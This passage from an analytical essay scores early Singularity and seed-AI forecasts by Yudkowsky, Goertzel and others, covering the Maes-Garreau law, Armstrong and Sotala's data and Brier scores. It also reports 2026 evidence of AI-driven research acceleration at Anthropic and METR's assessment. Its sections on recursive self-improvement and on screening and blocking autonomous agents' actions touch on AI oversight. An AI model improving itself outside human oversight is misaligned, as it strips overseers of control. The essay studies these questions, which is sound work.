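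Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but can't do science, and inferred that a small change in design makes an enormous difference. Hanson attributed more of the difference to people's ability to live and work together. Yudkowsky compared the chimpanzee to a phone number with one wrong digit, since dialling 90% of his number correctly would not reach 90% of him. But if this comparison holds, the small team's task looks harder, because the team would have to find every digit with few useful results along the way to show which ones were right.

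Garfinkel takes another argument from the same debate, that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. This limits how long the instructions for a brain can be, and suggests that the core program of an AI might be short. But a program's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to discover, and a newborn child with all those instructions still needs many years of experience before it can write software. So a short program is compatible with Hanson's belief that most of what makes a mind useful is its content.

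Both men admired Eurisko but drew opposite lessons from what followed. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, agreed with Lenat that Eurisko stopped improving because it knew too little. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had then spent fifteen years entering knowledge into Cyc, which still did not seem to work as well as Eurisko had. Hanson answered that no one had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. Cyc is evidence that people, or at least one company, can't enter enough knowledge by hand, but it doesn't show that an AI can manage without that knowledge.

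Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits later progress better, because enormous amounts of data and computing power have been central to that progress, although Hanson did not foresee the methods that used them. The companies that now lead the field are also far larger than the team Yudkowsky imagined.

Yudkowsky replied that the inventions of Engelbart's group only weakly improved the group's own abilities. Better tools made the team's work easier but did not make its members more intelligent, whereas an AI that improved its own mind would use the gain at once. This is a reason to expect fast progress once an AI can do useful work on itself. Until then, people have to write the program in the ordinary way, as Engelbart's team did, and the Institute wanted only a few programmers for that stage.

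## Forecasts by others in the same community

Ben Goertzel's company, Webmind, had the programmers that the Institute lacked. It employed 130 people at one point, and as many as 50 scientists and engineers worked on its AI. It ran out of money in spring 2001. That April, Goertzel (2001) predicted in *Webmind* that the remaining team could finish a first version within 9 to 24 months if it found new funding. He expected the program to know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, and to be able to rewrite its own source code within another couple of years. That implies a seed AI by about 2005, at the start of the Institute's forecast range.

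Goertzel expected the final stage, from deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence, to go more slowly than Yudkowsky did. He thought it would probably take years, not hours.

### Goertzel and Voss

Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that the Webmind team had already believed more than once that it was close to success. In 1999 the team thought real intelligence was imminent, then had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. At the end of 2000 it believed it was "almost there" again. The version it completed a few weeks later had hundreds of interacting settings and ran hundreds of times too slowly to be taught.

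Goertzel still described the machine as three-quarters finished. If that much had taken three and a half years, the last quarter would take about 14 months at the same pace, so his forecast of 9 to 24 months was reasonable if the fraction was right. In October 2010, he estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of what he called the same design. The two figures describe different programs, because the team had started a new implementation after 2001, but the drop suggests that in 2001 he did not know how much work remained. One of his engineers, who was going home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone, said it would take three months.

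Goertzel's later forecasts also depended on money. *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!*, a blog post from June 2006, relayed a report that his next company, Novamente, expected to reach human-level AI in six years with proper funding. It hoped to have an artificial infant in a simulated world by 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009. The same year, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference three years later he said he had seven years left, which kept the date at 2016. The New Atlantis (2009) noted his proviso that it would take ten years "if we really tried".

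In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly paid for the start of OpenCog, an open-source version of Goertzel's project, and he became the Institute's Director of Research. He and the Institute later drifted apart. By October 2010 he was arguing against its fear of AI in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. Earlier that month he had posted a budget for an "AGI toddler" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his usual term for human-like AI). It came to $25 million over five years, covering 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year, plus hardware and an office. He thought the job might take three to eight years, which moved his forecast for an artificial child from 2009 to about 2015.

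Goertzel wrote in the same post that he had examined himself for wishful thinking and still found the design sound. He conceded, as he had before, that timing was hard to estimate. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. He never got the full $25 million team, so nobody tested that forecast. Webmind came closer to a test, because it had dozens of developers, and they did not produce a thinking machine. In a more recent TechRadar interview, *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, he said human-level AI was another three to five years away.

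Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur whose ideas Goertzel admired, was just as optimistic. In a 2007 talk listed by AI Impacts, he predicted human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five. He thought that other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed.

Voss had explained his low opinion of the field in a breakdown that Goertzel quoted in 2001. He estimated that 80% of the people working on AI did not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought it was impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on narrow problems for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those still left had the wrong ideas. That leaves one in 625 researchers, and Voss added that nearly all of the researchers left lacked the resources to succeed. Anyone who believed this had little reason to judge their own prospects by the field's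 slow progress.

In October 2007, a commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" debated the critics at Amor Mundi's *superlative summary* (2007). The commenter took superintelligent AI seriously but, in listing the critics' complaints, agreed that Goertzel and Voss had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

### Dates on the mailing lists

Dan Clemmensen made the earliest forecast with a fixed date on the Extropians list, predicting in 1996 that the Singularity would happen within ten years. He later lost his paper from that April, but the writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and reposted it in *Paths to the Singularity* (Broderick 2002). In January 2002, a reader attributed a 2006 prediction to Yudkowsky that was probably Clemmensen's. When the subject came up again three days later, Yudkowsky said Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had predicted that date.

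Clemmensen replied that the date had been arbitrary but that he still believed it. He pictured a "phase change", in which the breakthrough needed to trigger the Singularity gets smaller as the world's computing capacity grows, until a single breakthrough by one person or a small group is enough. On this theory the Singularity could arrive without warning, so nothing that happened before 2006 could count against the date.

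He was also reassured that everyone he knew of who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, towards his own. But these people read one another's messages, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Other subscribers expected a longer wait. In October 2001 Clemmensen said most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050, though he sensed newer ones were nearer to 2015 or 2020. Spike Jones, whose question had started the exchange, expected about 50 more years before a hard takeoff. A year earlier, Eugene Leitl had thought the Singularity would most likely happen slightly after 2020, and said he would be "genuinely surprised" if it had not happened by 2050.

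Leitl was answering Andrew Lias, who thought it foolish to name a date at all. Lias wrote that the Singularity might happen by 2020, tomorrow, or in 2520. He worried that if the people who had thought hardest about the Singularity tied their warnings to a year and the year passed, others would distrust everything else they said, as they did with preachers who set a date for the Rapture. But he admitted that he too would be surprised if it came after 2050, and that he had private guesses he would not stake his reputation on. The archives therefore probably overstate the list's confidence, since members like Lias gave no date.

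Some members joked about setting a date. In *I've decided when the Singularity will occur*, Hales (2002) chose 21 December 2012, the end of the Mayan calendar, and set the time at 4 p.m. so that everyone could leave work early for the party.

The most explicit calculation appeared on the SL4 list in January 2003. Dani Eder proposed that the Singularity would follow once computers could do general design work more cheaply than people. He estimated that:

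- matching a human brain would take between 100 and 100,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second);
- a computer that did an engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million;
- the price of a teraflop would therefore have to fall to somewhere between $30,000 and $30;
- prices would reach those levels in 5 to 20 years, and putting the machines to use would take another 7.

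The total is 12 to 27 years, which gives 2015 to 2030. The whole 15-year spread comes from Eder's figures for the brain, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Michael LaTorra found the approach reasonable but replied that the inputs were too uncertain to narrow the date. He thought, for example, that people might put the new machines to use in much less than seven years.

According to AI Impacts, Eder had published an earlier estimate in 1993, arguing for 2035 based on the growth of computing and of the human population. This may be the source of the 2035 date that Yudkowsky credited from memory to Hans Moravec, because Moravec's first forecast on the same list was for a much earlier date. In 1978 Moravec projected that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace.

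### Whether the circle was unusually early

Vinge's dates were the best known in this community. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept both dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), a talk he gave at an AI conference in July of that year. His Singularity was easier to achieve than a seed AI, because he also counted enhanced human minds, people working through computer networks, and swarms of tiny networked devices. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. Moravec had become more cautious by 2009, when he expected machines to rival human intelligence "well before 2050".

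People outside these circles expected to wait longer. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, whose median estimate for when people could build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085. AI Impacts also records an informal poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, in which 41% of respondents thought AI would take more than 50 years to fully reproduce human intelligence.

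| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Singularity by any route | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | Singularity | By 2006 | Up to 10 |
| Leitl | 2000 | Singularity | Most likely just after 2020 | Just over 20 |
| Goertzel | 2001 | AI that rewrites its own code, if funded | By about 2005 | Up to 4 |
| Jones | 2001 | Hard takeoff | About 2051 | 50 |
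| Eder | 2003 | Singularity | 2015–2030 | 12–27 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 |
| Bainbridge's experts | 2005 | Machine equivalent to a brain | 2085 (median) | 80 |
| Novamente | 2006 | Human-level AI, if funded | About 2012 | 6 |
| Voss | 2007 | Human-level AI | Before 2017, probably before 2012 | Under 10, probably under 5 |

Forecasts on the mailing lists as a whole were early only by comparison with those of outsiders. Leitl's and Eder's were close to Vinge's and Kurzweil's, and Jones's was later than either. The very short forecasts came from Goertzel and Voss, who were trying to build the machine themselves, and from Clemmensen, who admitted that his date was arbitrary. The Institute's forecast was also very short. Its range begins in the same year as Vinge's but ends ten years sooner, and the Institute put the most likely dates only seven to nine years away.

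### Predicting within one's own lifetime

Many of these forecasters hoped to benefit personally. Leitl wrote that a gentle Singularity would give him a real chance of immortality, and Lias said his ambition was to become a god. So they may have chosen dates they could expect to live to see.

In October 2001 someone on the Extropians list wondered whether young people expected the Singularity sooner because they were used to faster change. Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected it sooner than Yudkowsky, who was 22. Leitl joked that 2040 or 2050 was a safe date to predict, because by then the forecaster could escape embarrassment in an old people's home or a cryonics flask.

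Yudkowsky took the joke seriously and replied that fear of looking foolish led people to plan for 2040 when the years from 2005 to 2020 held "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He repeated the range three months later without giving that figure. He said he would extend the range to 2025 if there were no organised effort to bring about the Singularity. He called 2050 absurd unless a war or a violent revolt against technology intervened, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

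The best-known version of the suspicion is the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly proposed in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that several male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, she plotted the dates they had predicted for this against the years in which they would turn seventy. The two matched, but she did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed a similar hope among enthusiasts for other technologies.

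Kelly collected new predictions and formulated the law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's lifetime. This claim is weaker than Maes's, because she thought the dates cluster around old age, while Kelly requires only that they come before death. He assumed that everyone lives to 100.

Yudkowsky's forecasts contradict Maes's claim, because he will turn seventy in 2049, about forty years after the dates he thought most likely. They satisfy Kelly's law, but so would any date up to 2079. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so his Singularity date of 2045 is 27 years after he turned seventy and three years before Kelly's limit. Even with this generous limit, only half of Kelly's cases fell within the predictor's lifetime, not most of them, as his law requires.

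Kelly's data were also poor. He reduced every forecast to one year, and often chose a misleading one. His chart lists 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the low end of a range, and 2004 for Nick Bostrom, who had spread his estimate across the whole century and beyond. It lists 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500 years". People who expect the Singularity centuries from now have little reason to publish a date, so a search for published dates will mostly find near ones even if fear of death doesn't influence the forecasts.

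### Armstrong and Sotala's predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested Maes's stronger claim on a larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If the forecaster named a year with even odds, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median. If the only date given was for a somewhat weaker AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years". Under these rules the Institute's range would become 2012, which is fairer than Kelly's 2005 but still later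 than either of the years the Institute thought most likely.

For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. As a rough comparison, about nine would have done so if all 55 had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the forecasters' deaths. There is little sign of the cluster Maes described. The test does not address Kelly's weaker law, which almost any forecast by a young person would satisfy.

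They found better support for another old suspicion, that people always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until the forecaster's career is over.

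By Armstrong's midpoint rule, Vinge's 1993 forecast was 24 years ahead and Eder's 2003 forecast was 19. Kurzweil's was also 24 years ahead, so all three fit the pattern. Goertzel, Voss and Clemmensen don't fit it, because they chose dates only a few years away. Their forecasts could soon be proved wrong, so a wish to avoid that cannot explain their optimism.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that marked predictions based on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups, Goertzel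 was among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation, and Grace published his figures.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
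| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but they suggest that people working on general intelligence expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey at a 2009 AGI conference that fits this. The specialists there disagreed strongly about timing, but most expected human-level AI within decades. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it.

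At least 62% of the AGI researchers' predictions in Armstrong's table were for ten or more years ahead. The forecasts from Novamente (six years), Voss ("less than ten") and the Institute (seven to nine) were therefore early even for AGI researchers.

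## What had arrived by December 2026, and how the forecasts score

No seed AI existed at the end of 2010 or 2020, so the Institute's whole range of predicted dates passed without one. But by 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work of building its successors. The founders had predicted a version of this process, and several of their forecasts can't be scored until it is clear how far the process will go.

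### How far self-improvement had gone

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. Because the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, the steep rise is probably more trustworthy than the exact share.

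Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and how it divides its computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic screened their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, so it must have blocked over 20,000 in August.

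METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied whether all this work was speeding up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power and headcount. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

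METR measured this with an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from companies other than Anthropic gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

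METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. Progress was therefore about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The same calculation with the lower figure of 1.4 gives 1.3 times.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR accepted no payment for the work and was willing to contradict Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's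 early-warning threshold for automated research.

The acceleration surprised many people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They underestimated the pace of progress, which the founders had overestimated.

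### Whether this counts as a seed AI

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, wrote that METR's findings raise a question for regulators about what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The answer also affects the scores here, because the term has become looser. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defining recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Recursive self-improvement was well under way in 2026 by that definition, but Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of a seed AI is stricter.

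His seed AI understands its own source code and rewrites both the code and its architecture. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web reports a share of 80% (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and The Decoder puts it above 90%. But Claude's abilities lie in an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts automatically, not in that code, and nobody, including Claude, can yet read most of those numbers as a programmer reads source code. Claude improves the software and experiments that produce the next model, but it does not rewrite itself.

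The definition also requires a loop, in which the AI uses its added intelligence to redesign itself again. There is some evidence of this from Anthropic, which took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude did as well as the person or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If better models choose better experiments, which then produce better models, this is more than the one-time gain of a compiler that compiles itself.

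Whether the loop can sustain itself is still an open question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three steps:

1. A more capable model supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

Davidson thinks METR's evidence makes the first step look much stronger than he had believed, and the third somewhat stronger. The second is doubtful because research also needs experiments, which require computing power that extra labour does not supply. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still limit gains later. He considers an ever-accelerating loop "far from inevitable", although METR saw no bottleneck ahead.

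Mowshowitz is more alarmed and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These extrapolations concern how much of the research AI does. They don't answer Davidson's question, because even if AI did all the research, each round of improvement could still be smaller than the last.

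People still directed the process at the end of 2026. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was warning against something his own company had not done. The systems of 2026 therefore meet part of the 1999 definition but not the later LessWrong version, which requires an AI to improve itself "without human intervention".

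### People, money and computing power

The laboratories that got this far are much larger than the team Yudkowsky wanted in 2003. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already had about 770 employees in November 2023. But small groups produced some of the crucial ideas. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors. Those groups relied on chip makers, other people's research and billions of pages written by the public. This is closer to the *Plan*, where a few people supply the main ideas and an industry does most of the work, than to the recruitment page.

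The small-team forecast might still come true if AI agents take over most of the research, since a dozen people could then direct the work of thousands. But large companies had to build the agents first, a stage the Institute expected its few programmers to manage themselves.

The *Plan* did better on money. Its top row, $100 million to $1 billion or more a year, was the only budget Yudkowsky thought would "definitely" be enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. By that figure, training a single model that was not a seed AI cost more than the yearly budget with which Yudkowsky had hoped to finish in 2005.

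Newer models cost more to train. Anthropic does not publish its training compute, but an outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, is about 10^27 operations. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would take about 700 million chip-hours and cost about $1.4 billion. The guess and the prices could each be several times too high or too low, but the Institute's $200,000 winter fundraiser would still have covered only a tiny fraction of the cost.

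The founders' estimates of computing power look more accurate for running a mind than for making one. Yudkowsky's revised figure for matching a person was 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers set in training) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token and produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^14 operations per second, and one that uses a tenth as many parameters needs about 10^13. The leading companies keep their models' sizes secret, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that his figure was reasonable for running a single copy of a very capable program.

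A training run of 10^27 operations would take more than 300,000 years on a computer performing 10^14 operations per second, and more than 300 million years on a hundred PCs from 2001, each performing a billion operations per second. Yudkowsky did not plan to train a network this way, so these figures apply to the method that worked and not to his own. Still, he had expected a cluster of ordinary computers to be enough for a seed AI, and nobody has come near building one with so little computing power.

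His dates for machine intelligence failed even though computers reached his hardware figures in time. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, in time for 2008. Supercomputers reached his older figure of 10^17 in 2018, seven years earlier than he had expected.

### The scorecard

| Subject | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | No seed AI by 2020; AI leads part of AI research, under human oversight | Wrong |
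| Team size | A few brilliant programmers (about 2003) | Large companies, supplied by a larger industry | Wrong so far; the *Plan* of 2000 was closer |
| Compute to run a mind | 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second | Probably about right for one copy of a large model | Plausible |
| Compute to create one | A cluster of ordinary PCs | Perhaps 10^27 operations to train one model | Wrong |
| Technical route | A mind that people design in detail and write as code | Networks trained on text, then by trial and error | Wrong |
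| Who would get there | The Singularity Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are closest; MIRI opposes the attempt | Wrong |
| AI and nanotechnology | Nanotechnology first, around 2010, unless someone hurried AI | No molecular nanotechnology; AI far ahead | Date wrong; order almost certainly wrong |
| Programming as AI's natural domain | AI would be an enormous help to programmers | AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory | Right |
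| Speed of the final stage | Weeks or hours | Not reached | Unresolved |

Yudkowsky was definite about the technical route. He rejected both "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" and simple principles with a lot of hardware. The successful method uses simple principles, a lot of knowledge and a lot of hardware. As Kaplan explains, developers first train a model to compress text, which amounts to predicting what comes next. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The training software takes great ingenuity to write and run at this scale, but nobody writes the model's concepts or rules of thought by hand.

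That settles how people could build such a system, but not how a mind is organised inside. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as many interdependent, specialised processes. A trained network might develop something like that on its own, in which case his theory of how a mind is organised could be partly right even though no one followed his method of building one.

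Yudkowsky also valued scalability, a property that trained networks turned out to have. The *Plan* includes a stage called "scalable software", meaning programs that improve qualitatively as the hardware improves. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he thought a more intelligent program would scale even better. But he treated scaling as one stage among many, useful partly because it would give ordinary buyers a reason to want faster machines, and he did not expect it to produce most of the intelligence.

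In a smaller forecast about hardware, Yudkowsky expected AI to make highly parallel chips useful, but the chips came first and helped to create the AI. He wondered why nobody put a thousand simple processors on one chip, and concluded that programmers did not know how to use them. He thought a self-optimising AI compiler would solve that problem and allow supercomputers with a billion processors. Graphics chips passed a thousand simple processors by 2012 because video games could use them, and researchers then trained neural networks on those chips.

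### Why programming scores well

The claim about programming had no date, but the *Plan* described success as a stage called "Ubiquitous AI", in which most everyday programming would consist of "taking an AI and telling it what you want, in natural language". People now program this way every day. Yudkowsky was unsure that the stage would happen and thought it could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", partly because such a jump in productivity might cause mass unemployment.

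His reason was only half right, since no one built a "codic cortex" into these models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the better explanation that reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. It works less well where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new line of research.

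In METR's latest tests, the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI is better at working with source code than at some other kinds of intellectual work, as Yudkowsky predicted.

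Still, he expected this skill to arrive through Flare and Aicore, and he thought the self-optimising compiler had to come before ordinary-language programming. Ordinary-language programming arrived without any of the three. The forecast deserves its good score because he stated it separately from those designs and because it was fairly bold in 2000.

### Who got there, and what they were racing

The Institute's own part in the forecast is the easiest to score, because the Institute never got past looking for programmers. Its successor wants nobody to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky allowed for other outcomes in the *Plan*, where he hoped that companies would adopt Aicore. But he expected them to supply applications for a design that belonged to the Singularitarians, whereas the companies of 2026 built on research from outside his circle.

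He was right that the work would not stay out of public view. The path he considered safest required that hardly anyone outside a small technical audience hear about the Singularity and believe in it. He thought this was probably impossible, because somebody would spread the idea even if his own group did not. By September 2026, Amodei was publicly asking the whole industry to slow down, and the Associated Press was explaining recursive self-improvement to newspaper readers.

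Nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines that Yudkowsky feared. He had called for a great effort to finish AI before nanotechnology, but it now looks as if AI would have come first anyway. The forecast that gave the Institute its deadline failed long ago, though strictly the race can't be scored until one of the two technologies exists in the form he described.

### A number for the date

A Brier score measures how far a probability forecast was from what happened. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the forecast probability, and squares the difference. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who answers every question with 50% gets 0.25 on each, whatever the outcome.

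The Institute gave no probability for its range, so scoring it requires an assumption. If 2005 to 2020 was a 90% range, with 5% left over at each end, the forecast implied a 95% chance of a seed AI by the end of 2020. None had arrived, so the score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90, more than three times as bad as the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

The assumption has some basis, because in October 2001 Yudkowsky said that the same years held "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". But that was a remark on a mailing list, and he did not say how he divided the remaining tenth. Other readings of the forecast change its score, but it still does poorly.

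| Probability assumed for 2005–2020 | Chance by the end of 2020, with the rest split evenly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 65% | 82.5% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 |

Even a forecaster who put only half the probability inside the range would have done worse than a coin flip. However, this is a single question, and a well-calibrated forecaster who says 95% will still be wrong one time in twenty. The score shows how large the penalty for confidence was in this case, but it does not by itself show that Yudkowsky was generally overconfident.

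His forecast for nanotechnology scores slightly worse. Scoring it takes less guesswork, because he stated a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. If he split the other 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it a 97.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2020, and the score is 0.95.

The dates of several other forecasts in this community have not yet passed. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, and Eder's range also ends in 2030. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. He was still giving that date in 2005, when the Institute's two most likely years were only three and five years away.

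### Whether the revisions made the forecast worse

Yudkowsky once gave 2025 as the date for AI, and may have given 2035 before that. In 1999 he also gave 2020 as the date for AI if work continued at the existing pace without his project. The Institute preferred 2008 or 2010. The table shows how far off each date would be if a seed AI arrived in one of three years, chosen only for illustration.

| Date | Error if it arrives in 2027 | In 2030 | In 2040 |
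|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 19 years | 22 years | 32 years |
| 2010 | 17 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 2020 | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2025 | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2035 | 8 years | 5 years | 5 years |

The old dates can be compared with the new ones even before a seed AI arrives. The midpoint between 2010 and 2035 falls in the middle of 2022, so any later arrival is closer to 2035. The midpoints between 2010 and the other two old dates, 2020 and 2025, are earlier still, so all three dates that the Institute passed over were better than the two it chose. The best of the three will be 2025 if a seed AI arrives before 2030, and 2035 if it arrives later.

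The probabilities support the same conclusion. If 2020 was a midpoint, the forecast implied an even chance that AI would arrive by about the end of that year, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecast centred on 2025 or 2035 would have implied a lower chance by then and earned a lower, better score. Moving the date to 2008 or 2010 worsened the score to about 0.90, on the assumption used above.

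Yudkowsky had already named 2008 in 1997, so his forecasts changed less tidily than a series of revisions would suggest. For several years he held both an early date and a late one, and the founding of the Institute settled which he would use. His overconfidence clearly grew. By January 2001 he was treating 2025 as a safe outer limit, but at the end of 2025 people still led almost all of the research at Anthropic.

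The older dates were not necessarily better reasoned. The computers on which Yudkowsky based his 2025 date existed by 2018 but did not lead to a seed AI. If one arrives in 2027, his date will have been close partly because two errors cancelled out: the hardware came sooner than he expected, and the programs took longer to make use of it.

The comparison with 2020 is the most informative because Yudkowsky held that date alongside his earlier ones, and the dates differed only because of the help he expected from his own project. If he had left out that help and kept the date he gave for everyone else, his error would have been about ten years smaller.

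## What the errors show about forecasting from the inside

Psychologists have found optimism like Yudkowsky's in people planning much smaller projects of their own, and have measured how large it is.

### How people misjudge their own projects

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe the inside and outside views, which they call the internal and external approaches. They found that people rely mostly on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable. Planners who do this tend to underestimate how long a job will take, even when they face a penalty for being wrong.

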